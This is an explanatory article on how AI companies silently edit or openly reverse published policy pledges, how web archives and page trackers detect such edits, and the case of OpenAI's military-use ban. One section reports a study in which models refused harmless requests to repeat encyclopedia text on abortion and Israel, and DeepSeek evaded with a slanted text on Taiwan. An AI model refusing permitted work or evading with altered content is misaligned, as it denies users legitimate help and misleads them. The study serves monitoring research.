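# Silent policy edits and announced reversals by AI companies

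## What separates a silent edit from an announced reversal

AI companies publish documents that list the uses they forbid to customers, describe the tests they will run before releasing a model, and set conditions under which they would hold one back. A pledge is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, whether or not the statement is legally binding.

AI companies often revise their published policies. *Published company policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's main safety document since September 2023. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries going back to February 2021. Many of these revisions reorganise a page or add a rule, but a few withdraw a pledge. Sometimes the company announces the withdrawal and explains it. In other cases it removes the pledge without saying so, and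 outsiders learn of the change only when someone compares the new text with an old copy.

### Where companies make pledges

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's models, and it binds those customers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) form a contract with the user, and users who break the usage rules can lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs, including people who use its models through another firm's product. A usage policy binds the company itself much less. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to grant chosen partners exceptions case by case. When a usage policy forbids weapons work, for instance, outsiders take it as a pledge that the company will not sell for that purpose, but they have no contract to enforce.

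A principles page states a company's values in general terms for the public, the press and its own staff, and it creates no contract with any of them. Google's *AI Principles*, for example, commit the company to deploying applications whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", but Google itself judges whether they do.

Commitment lists collect the promises a company has made to governments and industry bodies, and are mainly of interest to officials and policy researchers. Anthropic keeps one on its Transparency Hub, where it shows its practices next to the related pledges and archives earlier versions. It describes these commitments as voluntary.

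A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and on the safeguards each level of risk requires. Safety researchers, regulators and the company's own engineers read it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. These frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. As a result, Anthropic keeps two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and a Responsible Scaling Policy that it still describes as voluntary. It can therefore loosen the voluntary policy without changing the legally required one.

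### The White House and Seoul commitments

Many later disputes go back to two sets of promises. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House, which the law firm Jones Day summarised in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangerous behaviour, to protect the files that contain unreleased models, to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio, and to publish a report on each significant new model.

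The full text of the July commitments, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, has two limits that matter to anyone looking for a broken promise. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only models more powerful than the best then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. And the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, which is weaker than a promise to keep them until then. Eight more firms, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Three lawyers, Orzechowski, Wray and Shao, judged in *Biden administration secures commitment leading AI developers* (2023) that the July commitments were probably not directly enforceable.

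On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. They also reaffirmed the eight White House items almost one for one, so a company that signed both and deletes the first from its website has still promised most of the same things elsewhere. The signatories expected their approaches to change and promised to be transparent when that happened, "including their reasons, through public updates".

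### Four terms

A weakening change is an edit that permits something the document used to forbid, or removes a promise it used to make. Corrections, reorganisations and stricter rules do not count, even if the company makes them without an announcement.

In a silent edit, a company weakens or drops an earlier pledge without telling readers. In an announced reversal, the company itself publicises the change, names the earlier pledge and gives reasons for leaving it. In a partial acknowledgement, the company reports a revision in an announcement or changelog but omits or plays down how it weakens the pledge.

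The terms "silent edit" and "partial acknowledgement" overlap in one case. The first describes the change, and the second describes what the company said about it. Both apply when a company reports a revision but doesn't mention the pledge it removed. If the company mentions the pledge's removal but plays it down, the edit is not silent.

None of these definitions depends on motive. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, did refer to motive when it warned in February 2024 that firms might rewrite privacy terms "surreptitiously" to avoid a backlash, as quoted in VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training*. But the page looks the same whether an employee forgot to write a changelog entry or left it out hoping that nobody would look. Whether silence is evidence of concealment is a separate question, and it is easier to examine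 if "silent" does not already imply concealment.

### Four questions to ask of any edit

A silent edit usually differs from an announced reversal in whether the company said the document had changed, named what it dropped, said that this was a retreat, and gave a reason.

A hypothetical company's safety page says, "We will give outside testers at least thirty days with every new model before we release it." The company replaces this with "We will give outside testers access to new models before release where practical," removing the thirty-day minimum and the word "every". In the cases compared here, the new wording is the same and only what the company tells its readers differs.

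A company that cuts a month of testing from its policy might change the text without saying so. Or it might add "Updated for clarity" to its changelog. Readers would then know that something had changed, but they would have to find an old copy to learn what. The note would also be misleading, because clarity is a reason to reword a sentence, not to cut testing.

A fuller entry could read, "We have replaced the fixed thirty-day testing period with a flexible one, because models differ in how much testing they need." This is much more honest, but it still presents a loss for the testers as an improvement in the process.

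The company could also publish a post: "We promised outside testers thirty days. We are withdrawing that promise. Testers will often have less time, because we are not willing to release a month after our competitors." This post would be an announced reversal even if readers think the reason is bad, because the definition requires a stated reason, regardless of its quality.

| What the company tells readers | Says the document changed | Names what it dropped | Admits a retreat | Gives a reason for it | Classification |
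|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No | No | Silent edit |
| "Updated for clarity" | Yes | No | No | No | Silent edit with a partial acknowledgement |
| A "flexible" period replaces thirty days | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partial acknowledgement |
| "We are withdrawing that promise" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Announced reversal |

Whether the company named what it dropped matters most, so the answers should not simply be added up into a score. A reader who knows that the thirty days were removed can decide for herself whether that is a retreat.

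OpenAI's changelog contains entries near both ends of this range. In November 2022 the company wrote "We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI" and described the monitoring that would replace registration. Readers learned which requirement had ended, but not why. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses on 10 January 2024, but in the entry for that date it wrote only that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

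Calling a rule "clearer" doesn't show whether its substance changed, since companies do sometimes just clarify rules. In *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), a notice of changes that take effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI says it has "clarified" its restrictions on training rival models and its protections for children. A reader cannot tell from the notice alone whether those rules became tighter or looser. Summaries can also leave changes out. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gave customers advance notice and a summary of "some of the changes", but customers could not learn about the rest from that summary.

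### Hard cases

Suppose a company replaces "no use for selecting military targets" with "no use that harms people". The new rule covers far more uses, and the company can fairly say that it has tightened the policy in places. One way to test the change is to check whether the new text plainly forbids an act that the old text plainly forbade. The old rule clearly excluded a contractor who wants help choosing targets for an air force, but under the new one he can argue that accurate targeting spares civilians. The company has reopened a question it had publicly settled, so the change weakens the policy on that act, even if it strengthens the policy elsewhere. The same happens when a company replaces a flat ban with a balancing test of the kind in Google's principles.

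Moving a pledge to another page is harmless if the words stay the same, the new document has the same standing and readers can find it. Moving it from a usage policy to a blog post weakens it, because customers only have to follow the policy. OpenAI's November 2026 revision does the opposite by adding the company's existing national security principles to the rules customers must follow.

Sometimes a company deletes a pledge from its website and then says it still honours the pledge, as Anthropic did in 2025 over its White House commitments. The published text no longer contains the pledge, so the edit meets the definition of a weakening change. The company's behaviour may not have changed, but the company is harder to hold to its word, because a page that officials and customers can consult carries more weight than a line in a news story. A dated public statement that repeats the pledge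 in full would restore most of that accountability, while a general assurance such as "We remain committed to safety" would restore very little.

A company can also depart from a pledge without changing its text. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Some companies also did not keep the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute were among the first sixteen signatories, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed all four as having no framework in December 2025, ten months after the French summit. These departures are not silent edits because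 no text changed, so comparing old and new pages would not reveal them.

An edit that a company explains only after a reporter asks is still a silent edit, even if the explanation is full and sincere, because the company did not publicise the change on its own initiative. Anyone who read the page in the meantime had no warning that it had changed, and the company wrote its explanation knowing that someone had already found the edit. It is fairest to call this a silent edit with a later explanation, and to give the number of days between the two.

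### Changing a pledge, breaking it and hiding the change

A company changes a pledge when it alters the wording, and it hides the change if it doesn't tell readers. It breaks a pledge when it acts against wording that is still in force. Critics often call all three broken promises. This is unfair to companies that revise a policy openly, and it makes ignoring a policy that was never revised seem less serious than it is.

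A person normally cannot cancel a promise to someone else just by announcing that it is over, but AI companies usually reserve the right to revise their pledges. METR found some provision for updates in all twelve safety frameworks. So changing a pledge is not in itself a breach, unless the company had ruled that change out.

A Seoul signatory is free to revise its framework, but it has promised to be open about revisions and to give reasons, so it breaks that promise if it loosens the text silently. Anthropic went further in the 2025 version of its policy that METR quotes, promising to publish each new version before any change took effect and to record the differences in a changelog. Microsoft promised to make updates public "where appropriate", which leaves much more room for silence. The Seoul promise covers a company's approach to severe risks from its most capable models, so it does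 not apply to every rule in a usage policy. It also does not require a company to say when a revision weakens an earlier commitment.

The order of events matters too. If the invented company gives testers ten days while the thirty-day pledge is still on its page, it has broken the pledge, and deleting the sentence afterwards does not undo that. If it deletes the sentence first and cuts the testing a week later, its conduct has always matched the wording on its page, though testers who had planned around thirty days would still consider the pledge broken. An outsider needs to know the date the sentence was deleted to tell the two cases apart.

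## How archives and page trackers detect an edit

To find out when a company deleted a sentence, an outsider needs dated copies of the page from before and after the change. Web archives store copies of pages from across the internet for anyone to consult later. Page trackers follow a short list of documents and compare each new copy with the previous one. Either can supply the old wording, but a person still has to read it and decide whether the company dropped a pledge or only rephrased it.

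### From a web page to a list of changed words

Open Terms Archive is free software for tracking the terms of online services, and anybody can run it on their own server. According to its *Main concepts*, a contributor writes a short file for each document with the service's name, the page's address and the part of the page that holds the terms. The software then downloads the page several times a day and stores what it receives as a snapshot.

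Open Terms Archive's software first selects the part of the web page that contains the terms, which leaves out menus, footers and cookie banners. It then removes any adverts, pictures and navigation links within that part. Next, it filters out text that changes constantly without changing the policy, such as tracking codes inside links. A line like "Updated 3 days ago" would differ every day, so the software lets contributors convert it into a fixed date. If the cleaned text still differs from the last version, the software records a new one.

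It also keeps the raw snapshots, because the cleaning can go wrong. If a contributor's file cuts off the last paragraph of a policy by mistake, somebody can correct the file and extract the text again from the old snapshots, which would be impossible if the archive had kept only the cleaned text.

A diff program then lines up two versions. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, and marks everything else as removed or added. Suppose a company has this two-sentence policy:

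> Customers may not use our models to select military targets. We will publish test results before every release.

A month later the page reads:

> Customers may not use our models to select civilian targets. We will publish test results before every major release.

A diff strikes through the words that have gone and prints the new ones in bold:

> Customers may not use our models to select ~~military~~ **civilian** targets. We will publish test results before every **major** release.

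The edit keeps seventeen of the eighteen old words, and a reader can check the two changes in seconds. Both weaken the policy. A customer may now choose targets for an air force, and the company may release a model without test results if it calls the release minor. The second change only added a word, so anyone who searches a diff only for deletions will miss it.

A full rewrite defeats this method. Suppose the company had replaced the old policy with this one instead:

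> Nobody may use our technology to harm people. We share what we learn from testing with the public whenever we can.

The two texts now share only five words in the same order: "may", "use", "our", "to" and "we". The diff strikes out nearly all of the old policy and prints nearly all of the new one in bold. This is correct but useless, because the diff would look much the same if the company had made every rule stricter.

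A person has to split the old policy into single pledges, find the new clause that covers the same act as each pledge, and compare the two by hand. The second sentence of the old policy, for example, contains two pledges, one about what the company will publish and one about when.

| Old pledge | Nearest new clause | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers may not select military targets | Nobody may use our technology to harm people | The new clause does not mention targeting |
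| We will publish test results | We share what we learn from testing | A summary would now be enough |
| Before every release | Whenever we can | The deadline and the word "every" have gone |

The search has to cover the company's other pages too, since the company may have moved a clause. A removal is clearest when the pledge has no match on any page. If there is a partial match, careful readers can disagree about whether the pledge is gone, and a company could say in good faith that its ban on harming people still covers targeting.

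### Dating an edit

Snapshots alone show only that a company deleted a sentence sometime between the last snapshot that contains it and the first that doesn't. Suppose the invented safety page from the previous section promised outside testers thirty days in a snapshot from 3 March, but not in the next one, from 10 March. If the company cut a test short on 6 March, the snapshots don't show whether it broke the promise or had already withdrawn it.

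An investigator can often narrow the gap by checking other archives for a later copy with the sentence or an earlier copy without it.

Dating an edit narrowly requires a tracker's log of checks as well as its list of versions. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracker, lists one version of OpenAI's safety page from 12 May 2026, 06:15 UTC, and the next from 24 May, 00:02 UTC. If nobody checked the page in between, the change could have happened at any time in those almost twelve days. But if the tracker checked the page every day and records a new version only when the text changes, the edit came after the last successful check, which could have been on 23 May.

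The date on a policy can also be misleading, because companies often post the text before it takes effect. For example, on 9 October 2026 ConductAtlas logged a revision of Anthropic's usage policy that takes effect on 12 November.

A tracker may miss an edit that a company soon undoes, because the edit can begin and end between two captures. If a tracker captures a page every d days, it always catches an edit that lasts at least d days. If an edit lasts only L days, where L is less than d, and begins at a random moment between two captures, the next capture falls during the edit with probability L/d. The tracker therefore misses the edit with probability 1 − L/d. For example, a weekly tracker misses a two-day edit with probability 5/7, or about 71%.

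This assumes that captures come at regular intervals and all succeed, which is rarely true of general web archives. If captures come at random moments with an average gap of d days, the probability of missing an edit that lasts L days is e^(−L/d). With an average gap of seven days, a two-day edit would be missed 75% of the time and a seven-day edit 37% of the time. Weekly captures on a fixed day would be certain to catch the seven-day edit.

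Companies sometimes undo an edit this quickly. In October 2026 Meta added to its commercial terms a clause about using content from business customers' websites, and it removed the clause on 17 October, according to The Indian Express' *Meta deletes provision after experts flag 'broad' scraping permissions for AI training*. The news site Nieman Lab had published lawyers' objections two days earlier, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl*, so the clause stood for at least two days. If it stood for only two days, a weekly tracker would probably have missed it, while one that captures the page twice a day would have had about four copies.

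### Who watches AI companies' pages

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has much wider coverage than any tracker. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which the Wayback Machine collects pages. (Two of the four researchers work at the Internet Archive.) Its standard crawler, Heritrix, downloads a page and queues the links in it. This is fast, but Heritrix does not run the page's scripts. The "Save Page Now" feature captures a single page on request by opening it in a browser, which does run them. Someone who expects a company to change a policy can therefore save a good copy in advance.

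The archive stores each copy of a page under the date it was captured. It had almost 200,000 captures of CNN's home page made since 2010 when Weigle and colleagues studied them, but an obscure policy page may have only a handful, with long gaps between them. Nobody at the archive assesses the changes, so users have to pick out a page they suspect was edited and compare the copies themselves.

Open Terms Archive, by contrast, tracks few documents but captures them often. Its software supports many separate collections, and the one for generative AI covers 12 services and 56 documents. A server in Bremen has captured the English versions that apply in the European Union twice a day since 11 November 2025. A law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris started an earlier collection, which volunteers later took over. It followed 48 services and 141 documents from September 2023 to 1 December 2025. Because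 the current collection covers fewer services, the record of a small AI provider's terms may stop at the end of 2025.

People judge some of the changes in the Bremen collection. The Platform Governance Archive, a project at the University of Bremen, reuses the data and publishes briefings on important revisions, such as one to Anthropic's privacy policy. A separate project, Terms Watch, offered AI-generated summaries of changes in Open Terms Archive data. These summaries are quick to read, but they help find silent edits only if they mention any dropped sentences.

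Watchtower is a dashboard run by The Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter practices at AI companies and publicly criticises those that fall behind. It tracks violations of safety policies as well as changes to them, and publishes written analyses, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It can therefore catch a company that breaks its policy without editing it. Gallagher argues that xAI did this in 2025 by releasing a model above its own published risk limit. The analyses also interpret changes that a diff only shows. Because The Midas Project campaigns against the companies it analyses, a careful reader will check the quoted wording against a neutral archive.

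ConductAtlas sells alerts to businesses that depend on AI products. It lists 59 AI platforms and checks them daily "where we can". Five of the 59, including Google DeepMind, carry the label "monitoring pending". Each change gets a short summary and a severity rating.

| System | Coverage | Frequency | Who judges a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Pages across the whole web | Irregular, or on request | The user |
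| Open Terms Archive, generative AI | 12 services, 56 documents | Twice a day | Users, and researchers in Bremen |
| Watchtower | Safety policies of the main AI companies | No stated schedule | Staff of a campaigning non-profit |
| ConductAtlas | 59 AI platforms, five of them pending | Daily where possible | The vendor's summaries and ratings |

ConductAtlas gives no figure for the share of its alerts that are trivial. In mid-October 2026 its feed showed ten recent changes, eight rated medium and two rated high. Judging by their summaries, only two companies had withdrawn an assurance or a right. Cursor deleted a statement that it doesn't sell personal data, and Mistral AI narrowed its customers' right to object to new terms. The other eight changes mostly concerned new features, reorganised pages, and changes of name or date. They would be of no use to someone looking for dropped pledges,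 though some matter a great deal to customers. Ten entries are too few for a reliable rate, and the feed may leave out the most trivial changes, since none of the ten was rated low, a label ConductAtlas does use.

In a post for software developers, ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had changed its privacy policy five times in four days, and said the changes "may be minor or material". That distinction is what matters in a silent edit, and customers who receive the alert have to make it themselves.

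### A version history from tax filings

Sometimes an old text survives in tax filings, without an archive having to capture it. OpenAI's non-profit parent must file a tax return with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year and briefly describe its mission on the form. The IRS can use that description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. The news organisation ProPublica publishes the filings online.

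In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison explains that he copied out the statements for 2016 to 2024 and had an AI coding tool load them into git, which software developers use to store successive versions of a file. Git normally stamps each version with the time it was saved, so the tool gave each statement an artificial date to match its filing. Git could then display every edit as a diff, as if OpenAI had kept a public changelog. The wording had changed in five of the eight filings after the first.

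A tax filing is strong evidence. The organisation wrote it, had to submit it, and could not quietly replace it later, since the government holds a copy. The artificial dates don't weaken the evidence, because anyone can check Willison's text against the original forms.

But filings come only once a year, so a new wording in the 2024 return shows only that the organisation adopted it at some point after the 2023 return. By the formula above, yearly filings would have a 75% chance of missing a statement that lasted three months. The method also works only for the few sentences that the law requires a company to file. US tax filings don't include usage policies or safety pages.

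### How captures go wrong

Many websites now send a skeleton page with a script that fetches the text and inserts it. A crawler that does not run scripts stores only the skeleton. Open Terms Archive can run them before it captures a page, but its *Declarations maintenance* lists this as an option that is off by default. ConductAtlas set aside the acceptable use policy of Jasper AI, a writing tool, as a script-built page that needed a human to capture it. Its record for that page still looked complete, with a capture time, a digital fingerprint and a tick next to "Text extracted", although ConductAtlas had indexed no provisions from it.

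Archived copies of script-built pages can also mix content from different dates. When part of a page is missing from a capture, the Wayback Machine substitutes the copy of that part closest in time, whether earlier or later. Weigle and colleagues studied CNN's home page and found almost 15,000 captures between April 2015 and July 2016 in which the stories below the main one were captured more than two days before or after the page itself. The largest difference was 90 days. In a sample of 600 captures from September 2015 to July 2016, 45 had the same top headline. It apparently came from the Democratic convention at the end of that period, so most of those 45 copies showed news from after their own date.

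*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) pointed out that an archive labels a whole page with the capture date of its outer frame, although some archived pages combined parts captured more than a year apart. Nothing on the screen shows the mismatch, so an archived policy page could display text from March under a January date and give an edit a false date. To check the date, an investigator can download the raw file that the archive stored for the page. If the edited sentence is in that file, the page's date is right for it. If a script fetched the sentence, the investigator needs the capture date of the file that contained it.

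Companies often publish their safety frameworks as PDFs, which cause a different problem. If a company uploads a new PDF at the old address, the page that links to it stays the same, and a tracker that watches only that page will find no change. The tracker has to follow the PDF itself, which Open Terms Archive can do, according to its *Terms reference*. But if the company puts the new PDF at a new address and leaves the old one online, a tracker that follows the PDF will keep downloading the old document and find no change.

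Some services block trackers. Open Terms Archive calls a document "unreachable" when its address has changed or the service denies access, in which case no snapshot exists. The resulting gap widens the interval between t1 and t2. It does not show that the company wanted to hide an edit, since companies also block automated visitors to save costs or to keep their text out of AI training data.

Companies may also serve different texts in different countries. Search Engine Journal noted that two days after Meta withdrew its clause, the British preview of its advertising terms still contained the old wording, while the American version did not. A tracker in Bremen could miss an edit made only for American customers. If one snapshot comes from London and the next from New York, a diff may show an edit that nobody made.

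Trackers produce other false alarms too. In its summary of a May 2026 change to OpenAI's safety page, ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback. But the comparison below the summary shows every statement about testing and feedback in both versions. The only text missing from the new version was part of the page title and a fallback message, "Your browser does not support the video tag", which had appeared three times. Each message ended in a full stop, which added a sentence to the count. Without the messages, the count fell from eleven to eight, and ConductAtlas listed the difference as removals. It rated the change as low in severity, but a reader in a hurry could still have accused OpenAI of silently removing safety statements.

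A tracker can also falsely report an edit when its maintainers correct how it extracts text. Open Terms Archive's *Technical upgrades* gives the example of a policy with sections A, B and C, where the tracker had extracted only A and B. After a maintainer fixes this, section C appears in the next version as if the company had just added it. Conversely, if the tracker mistakenly stopped extracting a section, a pledge still in the policy would disappear from the record. Open Terms Archive therefore reprocesses the latest snapshot after each such correction and marks the result as a technical upgrade, so the next comparison shows only the company's changes.

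### What makes a snapshot credible

Weigle and colleagues note that people have used archived pages as evidence in court and against politicians who denied an earlier position. Such a page is stronger evidence if a sceptic can check who captured it, when and how, and whether anyone has altered it since.

ConductAtlas records a capture time, a method and a SHA-256 hash for its snapshots. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the company ever published the text, because a forger can hash a forgery. To establish publication, the reader has to trust whoever made the capture or find a second archive that independently captured the same words. Matching copies from two unconnected archives are much better evidence than one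 copy with a detailed capture record.

Showing that a sentence was absent from a page is harder than showing that it was present. A sentence hardly ever appears in a snapshot by accident, but it can be missing because a script failed, the download stopped early or the tracker selected the wrong part of the page. The first copy without the sentence therefore needs more checking than the last copy with it. The rest of that first copy should be complete, and later copies should also lack the sentence.

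Archives also change over time. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (Aturban, Nelson and Weigle, 2021) followed 16,627 archived pages in 17 public archives for fourteen months. Four of the archives moved to new web addresses and left no automatic way to find them. The moves affected 537 of the 1,981 sampled pages in those four archives. The researchers could not find 20 of these and found the other 517 with some detail altered, such as the original address or the recorded time of capture. Since dating an edit depends on capture times, an investigator should save a private copy of each snapshot with its full address and date rather than rely on a link alone.

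### Tracking what models do

An AI company can also change its policy without editing any page, by changing what its models refuse to do. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to detect such changes. It sends the same requests to several models every two weeks and records which ones they refuse.

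The researchers began with 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 from research on censorship in China. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics, because the neutral tone of encyclopedia articles makes a refusal more likely to concern the subject than the style. They used a fixed version of each page so that later edits on Wikipedia could not affect the results. The system sends the text of each page, preceded by the words "repeat after me:", to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which also receives a Chinese translation. It counts a response as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase from a set list, such as "I can't repeat".

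Overall refusal rates in the summer of 2025 ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, so this result suggests that the method can detect a real policy change.

The researchers also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages in the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate in that category reached 30% a week later.

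These percentages rest on very few pages. The 20% for GPT-5 came from two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Language models also give different answers to the same request by chance. Over the whole study, GPT-4.1 sometimes refused and sometimes repeated the same text for 173 of the pages. Dai and colleagues therefore sent several requests to GPT-4.1 another hundred times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated article, "Skilled worker". It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating the text the other 12 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that article in any regular round.

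The repeated tests show that chance does not explain GPT-4.1's refusals in September. They are weaker evidence of a change, because the researchers had no August test repeated a hundred times for comparison. A model that refuses a page three times in four would still accept it in a single test 25% of the time, but would accept it in three tests in a row less than 2% of the time, so a longer record of single tests does provide some evidence. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased.

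The researchers could not establish why the refusal rate rose. They speculate that OpenAI may have reacted to the debate over a bill against abortion medication, which Texas legislators passed on 3 September. The rise could also be a side effect of some other update to the model. Somebody at the company certainly made any edit to its web pages, whether or not that person meant to weaken a pledge, but a refusal rate may rise without anyone there deciding on it or even noticing.

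The reasons models give for refusing are little help. Almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned the length of the text, even after the researchers had shortened it and tried again. The model refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its length, although it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

AI Watchman's count of refusals also leaves out evasions, so a model that switched from refusing to evading would appear to have become more open. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it at first refused, but two months later produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". New models also phrase their refusals differently, and the researchers had to draw up an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5.

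Cost limits how far anyone can fix these problems. Dai and colleagues estimate that running one round a week on DeepSeek and the two OpenAI models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that enough repetition to measure chance variation could make it 100 times as expensive.

AI Watchman was built to find models that refuse too much, which is nearly the opposite problem from a weakened pledge. Its requests to repeat encyclopedia articles are harmless, and no usage policy forbids them. To find out whether a company had quietly stopped enforcing a ban on weapons work, researchers would have to send requests that the published policy forbids, repeat each one many times, and compare the results with those from before the change.

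## Pledges removed without mention: OpenAI's military-use ban, Anthropic's commitment list, OpenAI's mission

OpenAI dropped a ban on military uses in January 2024, and Anthropic dropped part of a list of government commitments in early 2025. Neither company told readers what it had removed, and both explained themselves only after outsiders noticed. A change to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings drew similar headlines in 2026. The press misdescribed the earlier filings, so this case also shows that readers can make too much of an edit.

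### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies forbade "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then published a new version, in which it told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported the deletion the same week and quoted both versions.

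OpenAI told readers that it had rewritten the page to make it "clearer" and "more readable", and its changelog has an entry for that date, but it did not mention deleting the military-use ban. In a way, such a deletion is harder to spot than a change made with no notice at all, because readers who have been given one explanation have less reason to look for another. Comparing the old and new versions would not have helped much either, since OpenAI rewrote so much of the page at once.

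To notice the change, someone had to remember the old rule and look for its replacement. The Intercept was well placed to do so because it had reported in 2023 that OpenAI was unwilling to say whether it would enforce its military-use ban as the Pentagon's interest in its models grew.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, told the reporter that the company had wanted "universal principles" that people could easily remember and apply, especially now that everyday users could build their own customised chatbots, called GPTs. Felix wrote that a principle like "Don't harm others" is broad but easy to grasp. When the reporter asked whether that principle covered all military use, Felix declined to say, but replied that nobody, including the military, may use the technology to develop weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems.

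In a later email, Felix gave a different kind of reason, saying that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission" and citing a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The update was meant to give "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". On 16 January, The Intercept noted that it had added an OpenAI statement on military use received after publication, probably this email.

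The two answers don't fit together well. If OpenAI had only made its rules easier to read, it would have been no freer to talk to DARPA than before. By saying that the update gave it the "ability" to have such discussions, OpenAI conceded that the old wording had been an obstacle. Anna Makanju, then its vice-president of global affairs, went further in an interview at Davos on 16 January. She described the old rule as essentially a blanket prohibition on military use and said many people had thought it ruled out projects they would approve of.

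The clarity explanation could still be true. OpenAI opened its GPT Store, a catalogue of customised chatbots, on the same day as the rewrite, and a short set of principles suits many amateur builders better than a long list of prohibited industries. Felix's last phrase, which joins two goals with "and", suggests that OpenAI rewrote the page for clarity and also used the occasion to drop a rule it no longer wanted.

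#### Was the old ban too broad?

OpenAI had a reasonable case against the old wording. Armed forces run hospitals, payrolls and disaster relief, and the phrase "military and warfare" covers that work as well as weapons. Read literally, the ban would have stopped OpenAI from helping to protect a military hospital against ransomware. The Intercept looked through the customised chatbots on offer and concluded that US military personnel were already using them for paperwork, apparently ignoring the ban.

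The ban seems to have covered such uses. Makanju called it a blanket prohibition, and The Intercept read it as a rule that would seem to exclude any official use by a defence ministry. One could argue that it was narrower, because "military and warfare" stood in a list of examples of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and filling in a procurement form carries no such risk. On this reading, OpenAI deleted a misunderstood phrase and left the real rule in place. But that conflicts with Makanju's description, and OpenAI would not have needed to delete the phrase to work with DARPA on cybersecurity.

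Sample requests from a military customer show most quickly what changed between the two versions of the policy. The verdicts here follow from the wording, since OpenAI never published its own.

| Request | Before 10 January 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Design a warhead | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Choose targets for an air strike | Forbidden | Probably forbidden as harm to others, but open to argument |
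| Plan fuel supplies for troops at the front | Forbidden as "military and warfare" | No rule mentions it |
| Protect a base's computers against intruders | Forbidden on a literal reading | Allowed, judging by the DARPA example |

Supplying fuel to an army is the clearest example of work the policy no longer prohibits. The old text excluded it, and armies can't fight without fuel, but planning its supply doesn't involve developing weapons or injuring anyone. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" leaves room to support the infrastructure of military operations as long as the work doesn't directly involve weapons development, narrowly defined.

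Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits who had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers on such risks, objected that the new policy seemed to put legality ahead of safety. Much weapons development and warfare is lawful, so a policy based on compliance with the law excludes much less of it than the earlier ban did. The Intercept quoted no expert who favoured the change, so the agreement among those it quoted is weak evidence of expert opinion in general, but readers can check the argument about the wording by comparing the two policies.

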